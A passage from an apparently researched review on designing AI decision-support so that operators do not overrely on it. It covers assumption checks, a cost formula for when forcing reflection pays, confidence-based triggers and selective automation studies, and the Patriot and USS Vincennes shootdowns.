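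The hardest objection is that operators may come to defer to the machine that questions them. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a reflection machine gives no facts or answers, so there is less to defer to, and that developers can now keep language models within a narrow conversational role. This reply works for open questions about values, such as what matters most to the patient. It works less well for Haselager's machine, which has to judge which evidence is strongest. When the machine asks a surgeon "Could this be spinal stenosis?", it is in effect suggesting a diagnosis, and the surgeon may order a scan simply because the machine mentioned the condition.

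### Assumption checks and what-if questions

Ghosh and colleagues tested which kind of question helps. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a check if their group had one, then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

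In the assumption check, people chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed to include it. In the what-if check, they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both checks, and a fourth did neither.

People who did the assumption check overrelied significantly less than those who did the what-if check, and their feedback was more accurate. But neither group differed significantly on either measure from people who did no check. The experiment is therefore a reason to prefer assumption checks to what-if questions, but not clear evidence that either is worth adding.

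The paper's results also conflict. In the raw results, the assumption group has the highest accuracy and the what-if group the lowest. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the order, with 33% for the assumption group, 52% for no check and 58% for what-if. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. Both reversals would make sense if the analysts had accidentally coded right answers as wrong, and the corrected model would then favour assumption checks. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so designers should treat the result as provisional.

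The advantage of assumption checks is plausible because they take less effort. A person can find an assumption by reading one step, whereas a what-if question requires imagining how a change would affect the whole plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant was unsure how to begin checking a draft. When asked for the assumption behind a step, this participant realised that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that was not in the source material.

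The assumption check required people to examine only one step, but on average they examined several, which suggests they were not just ticking a box. However, they were paid volunteers who saw the check five times, and staff who see it every day may be less thorough. The volunteers' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, since they rated doing both checks as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

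### Matching the content to the task

A workable rule is to show whatever lets the operator find an error in this case with less effort than deciding unaided, and to leave out the rest. The designer can apply it by asking:

1. **Can the operator verify the reason quickly, and would doing so expose an error?** If so, show the reason with a link to the evidence.
2. **Is the tool's probability calibrated on local cases?** If so, show it. If not, leave it out.
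3. **Does the organisation hold relevant evidence that the tool did not use?** If so, show it when it contradicts the advice.
4. **Does the decision depend on values?** If so, replace the recommendation with the relevant facts and a question.

If every answer is no, the bare advice is probably best, because an explanation that nobody can check may add only confidence.

For the outpatient on insulin, the tool would show the new dose beside the blood-sugar readings it is based on, so that staff can quickly spot a wrong reading, and it would ask no questions. For the thyroid nodule, it would show a calibrated probability and, if the patient's earlier scans contradict it, one line giving their dates and measurements. It would not add a paragraph justifying the score. For the frail cancer patient, it would show the expected survival with surgery and with comfort care, recommend neither, and prompt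 the doctor to say which of the patient's wishes each option would serve.

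## Switching between prompting and reliance case by case

The thyroid tool may put one nodule's chance of cancer at 1% and the next one's at 45%, but so far the doctor has to judge both before seeing the tool's estimate. A designer can save much of that effort with a trigger, a condition that determines when the tool asks for independent thought. To set a trigger, the designer has to know how high the chance of wrong advice must be before a prompt is worth the extra effort.

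### When forcing pays

The earlier test of whether forcing raises accuracy treats all errors as equally bad and the operator's time as free. A fuller version needs six quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the advice is wrong;
- *c*, the rise in the share of right decisions that forcing brings when the advice is wrong;
- *r*, the fall in that share when the advice is right;
- *W*, the loss from a wrong decision when the advice was wrong;
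- *R*, the loss from a wrong decision when the advice was right;
- *k*, the cost of the extra time, in the same units as *W* and *R*.

Forcing pays if its expected gain exceeds its expected cost:

*q* · *c* · *W* > (1 − *q*) · *r* · *R* + *k*

Collecting the terms in *q* gives the threshold, the chance of error above which forcing pays:

*q*\* = (*r* · *R* + *k*) / (*c* · *W* + *r* · *R*)

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *c* was 0.19 and *r* was about 0.05. The value of *r* is back-calculated from overall accuracies of 56% without forcing and 57% with it, when the AI was right 75% of the time. If time doesn't matter and all errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold drops to 0.05 / 1.95, or 2.6%.

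The time that forcing takes raises the threshold. Setting *k* at 0.01*R* means that the hospital would accept one more ordinary error in 100 cases to avoid spending that time on all 100. If forcing takes 30 seconds per case, the hospital would accept one more error to save 50 minutes of a doctor's time.

| Cost of time per case | *W* = *R* | *W* = 2*R* | *W* = 10*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 12% | 2.6% |
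| 0.01*R* | 25% | 14% | 3.1% |
| 0.05*R* | 42% | 23% | 5.1% |

These percentages are imprecise. Rounding in the published means alone could put the equal-loss threshold anywhere from about 16% to 25%. The difference between 56% and 57% was also not significant, and each figure has a standard error of two points. The true loss when the AI is right could therefore be zero, in which case forcing would always be worthwhile if the extra time didn't matter. It could also be ten points, which would put the threshold above a third. A hospital should use the formula with its own figures and treat the meal figures as an illustration.

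If errors in both directions become twice as harmful, *W* and *R* both double, and the threshold changes only because time matters less. The threshold is lower when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, and in a yes-or-no decision this imbalance reverses with the advice. When the thyroid tool wrongly advises against a biopsy, following it can mean a missed cancer, while rejecting the same advice when it is right means a needless biopsy. When the tool advises a biopsy, the two losses are reversed. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, and *c* and *r* are the same in both directions, forcing is worthwhile above a 2.6% chance of error for reassuring advice but only above 72% for alarming advice. A designer with a limited number of prompts should therefore use most of them on reassuring advice.

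The weakest assumption is that *c* and *r* stay fixed as *q* changes. The AI in the meal experiment was wrong one time in four. People who see an error once in 50 cases may check the advice less carefully when prompted, which would lower *c*. If operators notice that prompts appear mostly when the tool is likely to be wrong, they may treat the prompt as a reason to reject the advice, which would raise both *c* and *r*.

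### What a trigger has to find

Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. With the meal figures, forcing on every case would correct about 9.5 decisions and spoil about 47.5, a net loss of 38. Suppose also that a trigger picks out 100 cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors. Forcing on only those cases would correct 5.7 decisions and spoil 3.5, a net gain of about two. That is much better than forcing on every case, but the gain is small even with a fairly good trigger.

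If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, forcing people to think in all 1,000 cases gives a net gain equal to avoiding 47.5 ordinary errors. Forcing them to think in only the 100 cases still gives a larger gain, 53.5, and takes a tenth of the time.

| Trigger | The tool prompts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **AI confidence** | The tool's confidence is low | Misses confident errors |
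| **Disagreement** | The operator's own answer differs from the tool's | The operator has to answer every case first |
| **Unusual input** | The case is unlike those the tool learned from | Many unusual cases are easy |
| **Stakes** | One kind of error would be much worse than the other | Says nothing about whether the advice is wrong |
| **Operator's trust** | The operator trusts the tool very much or very little | Trust is hard to measure |
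| **Random selection** | A case comes up by chance | Most prompts concern right advice |

Confidence is the easiest trigger to add because most tools already produce it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version called selective friction, in which the operator always sees the prediction and a yellow flag appears when the model's uncertainty falls within a chosen range. The paper assumes that the uncertainty is well calibrated and that operators have learned what the flag means. Even then, a flag may be too weak. One design in the meal experiment showed the AI's confidence only when it was low, and people did no better with that design than with a plain explanation. A trigger should probably make people do something that takes effort, such as giving an answer, rather than just add a symbol to the screen.

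Disagreement between a doctor and a tool is a useful sign that the tool may be wrong. If the doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and the tool on 90%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 26% of cases. The tool will be wrong in 31% of those, compared with under 3% of the cases where they agree. Real doctors and tools tend to find the same cases hard, so agreement is weaker evidence that the tool is right than in this example. And since the doctor must answer every case before any disagreement can show, using disagreement as the trigger doesn't reduce the number of cases the doctor is forced to think through. It is better suited to deciding which cases go to a second reader.

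A check for unusual inputs can catch cases that a confidence check misses. The imaginary loan scorer could give a gig worker a confident score even though its training data contained few gig workers. Software can measure how much a new case differs from the training cases and prompt the user when the difference is large, regardless of the score's stated confidence.

Random selection is the only trigger in the table that is certain to reach some of the errors nobody suspects, even though it looks wasteful. It also gives a fair estimate of how often those errors happen. If a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen cases that set off no other trigger and finds no errors, the true error rate among such cases is very probably below 1%.

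The remaining option is to decide when to prompt from the operator's trust instead of from the case, since an operator who currently trusts the tool too much has more to gain from a prompt. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had doctors diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected correct AI diagnoses 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher.

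Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant respond to these trust ratings, in that task and in one where lay people answered science questions. It gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce underreliance. But the method needed a trust rating after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer trust from behaviour alone. Few doctors would rate a tool 50 times a day, and those who did might soon give the ratings little thought.

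An operator's habits may be easier to record than their trust. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people who overrely more also decide faster, and suggested choosing the kind of help to suit a person's rate of overreliance. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that *k*, like *c*, differs between people, because a prompt takes more time from someone who would otherwise accept the advice at once.

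### Accepting confident answers and sending on the rest

A designer can go further and accept the tool's answer without involving an operator whenever the tool's confidence is above a threshold, leaving people to decide the other cases. Cohen's team calculated a selective-automation rule based on this idea for visual puzzles, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested the idea on a realistic task.

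Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. People decided instead for the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower.

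| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI above the threshold, people below it | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Splitting cases this way improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the low-confidence ones. If they do worse, handing those cases to them lowers accuracy and takes extra time.

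These figures overstate the method's benefit a little. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, though any threshold up to about 0.74 gave some improvement. The raters who saw evidence also worked in a later round, open to people who had already practised the task, so practice may explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a cleaner comparison, within one round, evidence raised the average rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

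In the same experiments, raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence relied on it too much. Compared with raters who had no help, those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. A tool that hands a case to a person because its own verdict is doubtful should therefore usually hide that verdict.

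But this advantage did not last. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A hospital that measures *c* and *r* when it installs a tool will need to measure them again once its staff have some practice.

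### Thresholds with a promised error rate

Choosing the threshold that worked best in the past does not guarantee anything about future errors. Two methods from late 2026 instead calculate the threshold from the error rate an organisation will tolerate.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns while it runs. Each time a person decides a case, the software uses the answer to correct the AI's predictions and confidence on similar cases. For instance, if a driving system has misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, the software lowers the system's confidence at similar junctions. It compares each new case with those people have already decided, and accepts the AI's answer only if the AI's confidence is high enough to keep the total error rate below the limit. It also sends people some cases at random, and is more likely to choose cases it would learn more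 from.

In a test on workplace hazard videos, with a 5% limit, the method sent 21.7% of cases to people, compared with 57.1% for an older method that only calibrates the AI's confidence. Across four tasks, it cut the number of human decisions by 25% to 81% compared with other methods.

The guarantee assumes that cases keep coming from the same mix and that the person is always right. The first assumption fails if, say, the hospital starts to serve a new group of patients. The second held in the experiments because the data set's reference answers stood in for the person. If real reviewers erred on a tenth of the 21.7% of cases sent to them, the error rate would rise by about two percentage points, so a guaranteed 5% could turn out to be 7%.

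*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to test a tool before anyone relies on it. One AI answers a question and another scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, for up to ten rounds. Experts first judge a sample of the answers. The method then looks for a passing score and a number of rounds that keep the error rate among released answers below a set limit, with 90% confidence. If it finds no such combination, every case goes to a person.

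A test of this method used questions about company financial reports, with graded answers standing in for the experts' judgments and a limit of 5%. After 1,000 judgments, the AI could release an average of 2.5% of answers without review. After 5,000, it could release 24.17%, of which about 1.2% were wrong, so even after that much checking, about three quarters of the answers still needed review.

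The number of judgments needed depends on how far the tool's true error rate lies below the limit. It grows with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. In a simulation, a margin of five percentage points required 600 judgments and a margin of one point required 16,300. For a small clinic, this could easily be more work than reviewing every case.

A buyer also needs to check which cases the error limit covers. Cho and Sun limit errors among the answers the AI releases, while Zhang and colleagues limit errors among all cases, including those people decide. If people decide 21.7% of cases without error, a 5% limit across all cases would allow up to 6.4% of the AI's answers to be wrong. Neither limit applies to each type of patient separately, so errors could still be concentrated in one small group.

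### Software that learns which help to give

A threshold gives the tool two options, but a tool could choose among several. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to pick the kind of help for each person and question. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. "Offline" means that the software learned from existing records instead of experimenting on people while it learned.

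People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the software received five facts:

- whether the participant was high or low in need for cognition;
- which topic decided the question (intensity, goal, medical condition or safety);
- whether the AI's advice was right;
- how well the participant had done on that topic so far;
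- how well the participant had done on three opening questions without help.

These make 64 possible situations, or states. In each one the software could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or the recommendation and explanation on request. The reward was

(1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

where *p* is 1 if the participant answered the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answered a test question on the same topic correctly without AI. The weight *λ* sets the goal. At 0, the software learns to maximise accuracy now, and at 1, to maximise learning.

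The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions while the kind of help they received varied largely at random. This gave about 3,400 answers across 256 combinations of state and help, or only about 13 per combination. The software used this data to produce policies, which are rules that assign a kind of help to every state. Two experiments then tested the policies on new people.

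| | First test, 316 people | Second test, 964 people |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's own accuracy** | 71% | 73% |
| **Compared with** | Always giving advice and explanation | The same, always giving only an explanation, and random help |
| **Effect of the accuracy policy** | More right answers, for people high and low in need for cognition | More right answers than every comparison, for both groups |
| **Where people beat the AI** | High group, 75% | Low group, 77% |
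| **Effect of the learning policy** | Low group learned more than with the accuracy policy, but not more than with constant advice | No significant effect on learning |

The accuracy gains were clear and held up in a larger experiment. The learning gains were weak at first and then did not replicate. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second test gave people too few questions to learn from. A combined policy (*λ* = 0.5) did not differ significantly in accuracy from the accuracy policy.

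However, the accuracy gains are much less impressive because the software chose what help to show using information about whether the AI's advice was right. Buçinca's team used this information in place of a measure of the AI's uncertainty and acknowledge that it "is not realistic". The accuracy policy often withheld help when the AI was wrong and mostly showed the AI's recommendation or explanation when it was right. No hospital has a tool that can do this, because software that could detect wrong advice could correct it.

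The study is more useful as an estimate of what a perfect trigger could achieve. People high in need for cognition were right 59% of the time on their own. If they had followed all the correct advice in the first test and been right 59% of the time on the other questions, they would have scored about 88%. They actually scored 75%, four percentage points above the AI. With a real trigger, which can only estimate when the AI is wrong, they would probably score lower than that.

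Some smaller findings do not depend on the unrealistic input. When advice was available on request, people low in need for cognition asked for it 21% of the time and people high in it 52% of the time, so many operators will usually decide without advice if they have to ask for it. The best policy for accuracy was nearly the same for both groups, so a designer who only wants accurate decisions can probably do without a personality questionnaire.

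Another finding suggests that people can overrely on a tool even when they think about its reasons. In the second test, people low in need for cognition who received only explanations overrelied more than those who also received recommendations, yet they learned more. They may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was still a true statement about exercise, but an irrelevant one. Prompting people to think about the tool's reasons will not protect them if those reasons are plausible but irrelevant.

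### Errors that trip no trigger

Triggers based on confidence miss the errors a tool makes with high confidence. Based on the accuracy figures in the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were above the confidence threshold, so no one reviewed them. This happened even though the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, because most sentences had high confidence, and a small error rate on many sentences still produces many errors.

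Requiring several high confidence scores in a row does not solve this. Cho and Sun tested rules that released an answer only after a run of high scores from the checking AI. When the rule required three scores in a row of at least 0.90, 8.17% of released answers were wrong. Requiring five in a row of at least 0.95 still gave 5.72%, above the 5% limit. If the checker misreads a table the same way each time, repeating the check adds very little. On an especially hard set of questions, 13% of answers that reached 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first reached it later. Extra attempts gave the AI more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker scored highly.

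Operators might compensate by learning from experience how far to believe the tool's confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, an AI reported which colour of moving dots was more numerous and how confident it was. The colours were equal in number, so people could judge whether the AI was right only from its confidence. They got immediate feedback, and the AI was right half the time.

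| How the AI reported its confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that overstated or understated its confidence, and they did it within about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which a person converts the confidence the AI reports into a belief about its accuracy:

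log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = *b* + *w* × log-odds the AI reports

Here *b* is the person's basic trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give to changes in its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. People began by trusting the AI somewhat too much, taking a reported 50% to mean about 65%. When the AI was overconfident, *b* fell steeply, and it fell fastest after confident mistakes.

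People found reversed confidence much harder to handle. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups. They had stopped using the AI's confidence, with *w* close to zero, but had not learned that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. A tool is unlikely to have reversed confidence in every case, but it might well have it for one kind of case, such as scans from a machine that produces unusually sharp and misleading edges.

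The experiment also made learning far easier than it is at work. The tool's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%, and feedback was immediate. When operators learn outcomes late or never, the designer has to calibrate the tool's confidence, because operators will not be able to do it themselves.

### Silence and alert fatigue

If a tool prompts the doctor to think only about doubtful nodules, the doctor will reasonably take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a nodule is fine. This is partly correct. In the example of 1,000 cases, the tool was wrong 5% of the time overall but only 2.2% of the time when the trigger did not fire. However, operators may treat 2.2% as zero. Skitka's students did something similar when their aid gave no prompt.

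Mixing treatments changed how people behaved in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Some people always saw the AI's advice before answering, and others saw it first on only some questions. Without time pressure, people in the mixed group overrelied more on the advice they saw before answering, and answered faster. Receiving it less often seems to have made it more persuasive. Testing only the prompted cases would miss this increase in overreliance.

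In the largest trial of a trigger in real work, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a language-model tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The clinician works without advice, and the tool checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers a comment that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

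Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors who read the records. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study together, and both had an interest in a good result.

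An earlier version gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Making the tool start by itself meant clinicians no longer had to recognize when they needed help, but it produced too many alerts. In testing, gaps in the patient's history set off red alerts so often that Penda relaxed that rule, though missing vital signs still triggered one. Because of a programming mistake, acknowledging one red alert could also set off another check, which trapped clinicians in a series of pop-ups. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians may begin to ignore the alerts when the threshold is too low.

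The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Red alerts remained common, although the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take the fall as a sign that clinicians improved. That is plausible, but clinicians may also have learned which entries set off an alert. Green ticks may have given some false reassurance, since a clinician could easily take a tick beside a diagnosis as confirmation when it means only that a language model flagged no problem. Errors still fell overall, so any false reassurance did not cancel the benefit of the alerts.

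Alert fatigue also limits how far a designer can follow the formula. When missed errors are ten times as harmful, the formula sets the threshold for forcing at a 2.6% chance of error. There, only about one prompt in 40 would concern wrong advice. Operators who find nothing wrong 39 times will probably not look hard the next time, and *c* will fall well below the 0.19 that people managed when one answer in four was wrong. If *c* fell to 0.05, the threshold would rise from 2.6% to 9%. For rare but severe errors, it may be better to send a few cases to a fresh second reader than to prompt the same doctor dozens of times a day.

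### Setting the triggers in one hospital

For the thyroid nodules, the hospital does not yet know *c* or *r* for its own doctors, so it should measure them before using a trigger. It could have doctors answer first on a random half of the cases and see the advice at once on the other half, then compare their decisions with later scans and biopsy results. The tool's calibrated probability gives *q*. If the tool advises against a biopsy and gives a 1% chance of cancer, there is a 1% chance that the advice is wrong, and the doctor can see the advice at once. At 6%, the doctor should answer first, unless the hospital's own figures put the threshold above that.

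The hospital should also make the doctor answer first on about one in 20 of the remaining nodules, chosen at random, to find out what the trigger misses. The screen for the other nodules should show the probability without a green tick or the word "normal".

The insulin tool needs triggers based on stakes and unusual inputs. It should stop and ask staff when a reading is missing or implausible, when the patient reports illness, or when the new dose would exceed a set limit. It should also do so when the patient cannot explain a low reading, because too much insulin can cause harm within hours, usually sooner than too little would.

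No trigger is suitable for the frail cancer patient. Even when the tool is highly confident about survival, the doctor can't tell from that which outcome the patient would prefer, and so has to ask every time.

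## Decisions with little or no time to reflect

A trigger only helps an operator who has time to respond to it. During the Iraq war in 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defense battery had about a minute to decide whether a radar track was a missile heading for them. They followed their system and shot down a British aircraft. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had less than a minute to make his final decision about an approaching aircraft. His crew misreported what their system showed, and he shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

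### The Patriot batteries

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes of the accident. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. Their training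 had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder. A working transponder would have prevented the accident, but the British list is more useful to designers because it includes things they can change.

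Patriot batteries also shot down a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal account of both accidents by a psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years. After the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18, killing its pilot.

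In the F-18 case, the officer had either forgotten or never known that the machine now made the decision to fire, so nobody accepted bad advice. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there is often too little data to establish exactly why such accidents happen. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of nine enemy missiles stopped and the ninth probably stopped too. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, in a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At that rate, about one in 20,000, a trial of 5,000 flights would have more than a three-in-four chance of showing no such error. Yet enemy missiles were so rare that these two errors made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements.

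### The USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues claim that the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) only partly supports this claim. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a code that civilian aircraft use. But military aircraft can send such codes too, and Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

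The crew's own equipment also gave them a false cue. An operator had aimed an identification device at the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. It displayed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The crew trusted this wrong signal and overlooked correct data, so the case involves both overreliance on the system and neglect of it.

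Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing. He said later, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

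The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. The cause of the misreading is uncertain. Navy medical experts suggested that operators under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, but Fogarty noted that someone might have confused range with altitude.

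### Putting the judgment somewhere else

Neither crew could have made good use of a 30-second delay or a list of questions. A designer can instead move the judgment earlier, assign it to someone less busy, give the operator more time, or openly let the machine decide.

A team design pattern is a reusable way of dividing work between people and machines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one, mixed control, in which the machine does the tasks that raise no moral question and the person takes over when one arises. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes three patterns that differ in how much the AI does alone. They include explanations of the AI's reasoning, but an operator with only seconds to decide will hardly be able to read them. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) draws on research into situation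 awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, to make human control something designers can build and check.

The patterns place human judgment before, during or above the operation.

| Place of judgment | What the person does | What the machine does | Risk when time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Sets targets, limits and acceptable risk | Acts within them | The rules do not fit the case |
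| **During, by approval** | Authorises each action | Finds and classifies targets, then waits | The person approves without checking |
| **During, by mixed control** | Takes over moral decisions | Does everything else | The person notices the moral question too late |
| **Above** | Watches and can intervene | Acts unless stopped | The person cannot catch up with events |

Patriot can work in two of these ways. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

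Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, favour having people make the judgments before the operation. They compare this to how many Western armies already treat junior officers, where a commander states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to act. They argue that as machines become more autonomous, closely controlling each action amounts to micromanagement. Their case is conceptual, and they accept that machines meet some of the principles behind this kind of command only in some contexts. The Tornado shootdown shows the main danger of judging in advance, because people had set Patriot's criteria beforehand and made them too broad.

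Rules made in advance may also require other people to change what they do. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that US forces would treat aircraft over the Gulf as harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was at about 13,000 feet on a normal climb, so the rule would have protected it only if airliners also finished climbing before they left land. Fogarty recommended that change separately. Crist rejected the message to Iran because talks through the international aviation authority already covered the matter.

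Giving the decision to someone with more time works only if that person has independent information. The Vincennes's captain consulted his superior, who agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft first. The superior had no usable live data link, so he had to rely on the crew's description. The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft with his own ship's equipment and decided that it was no threat, partly because of its course relative to the Sides. His opinion would have been more useful than the superior's approval.

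After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people who could see more of the airspace, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to ask permission. Hawley writes that the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

Waiting can be safer than asking. The formula for deciding when forcing pays also works for a delay before firing, if the person or the system checks the track again at the end. Let *q* be the chance that the track is a friendly aircraft, *c* the share of such mistakes that the wait would expose, and *r* the added chance that a real missile gets through. *W* is the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft and *R* the loss from a missile hit. Waiting pays if

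*q* · *c* · *W* > (1 − *q*) · *r* · *R*

Suppose that half of such tracks are friendly, and that a 20-second wait would expose half of the mistakes but let 10% more of the real missiles through. Waiting is then the better choice unless a missile hit is more than five times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft. These numbers are invented, but an army could estimate *c* and *r* from recorded tracks before a war.

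### Whether training can replace friction

If there is no time for friction during the decision, training beforehand might have the same effect. The most direct evidence is Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with young members of the public. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used its wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with time limits of ten or seven seconds.

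In each round, participants answered first. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

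| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still being tested" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

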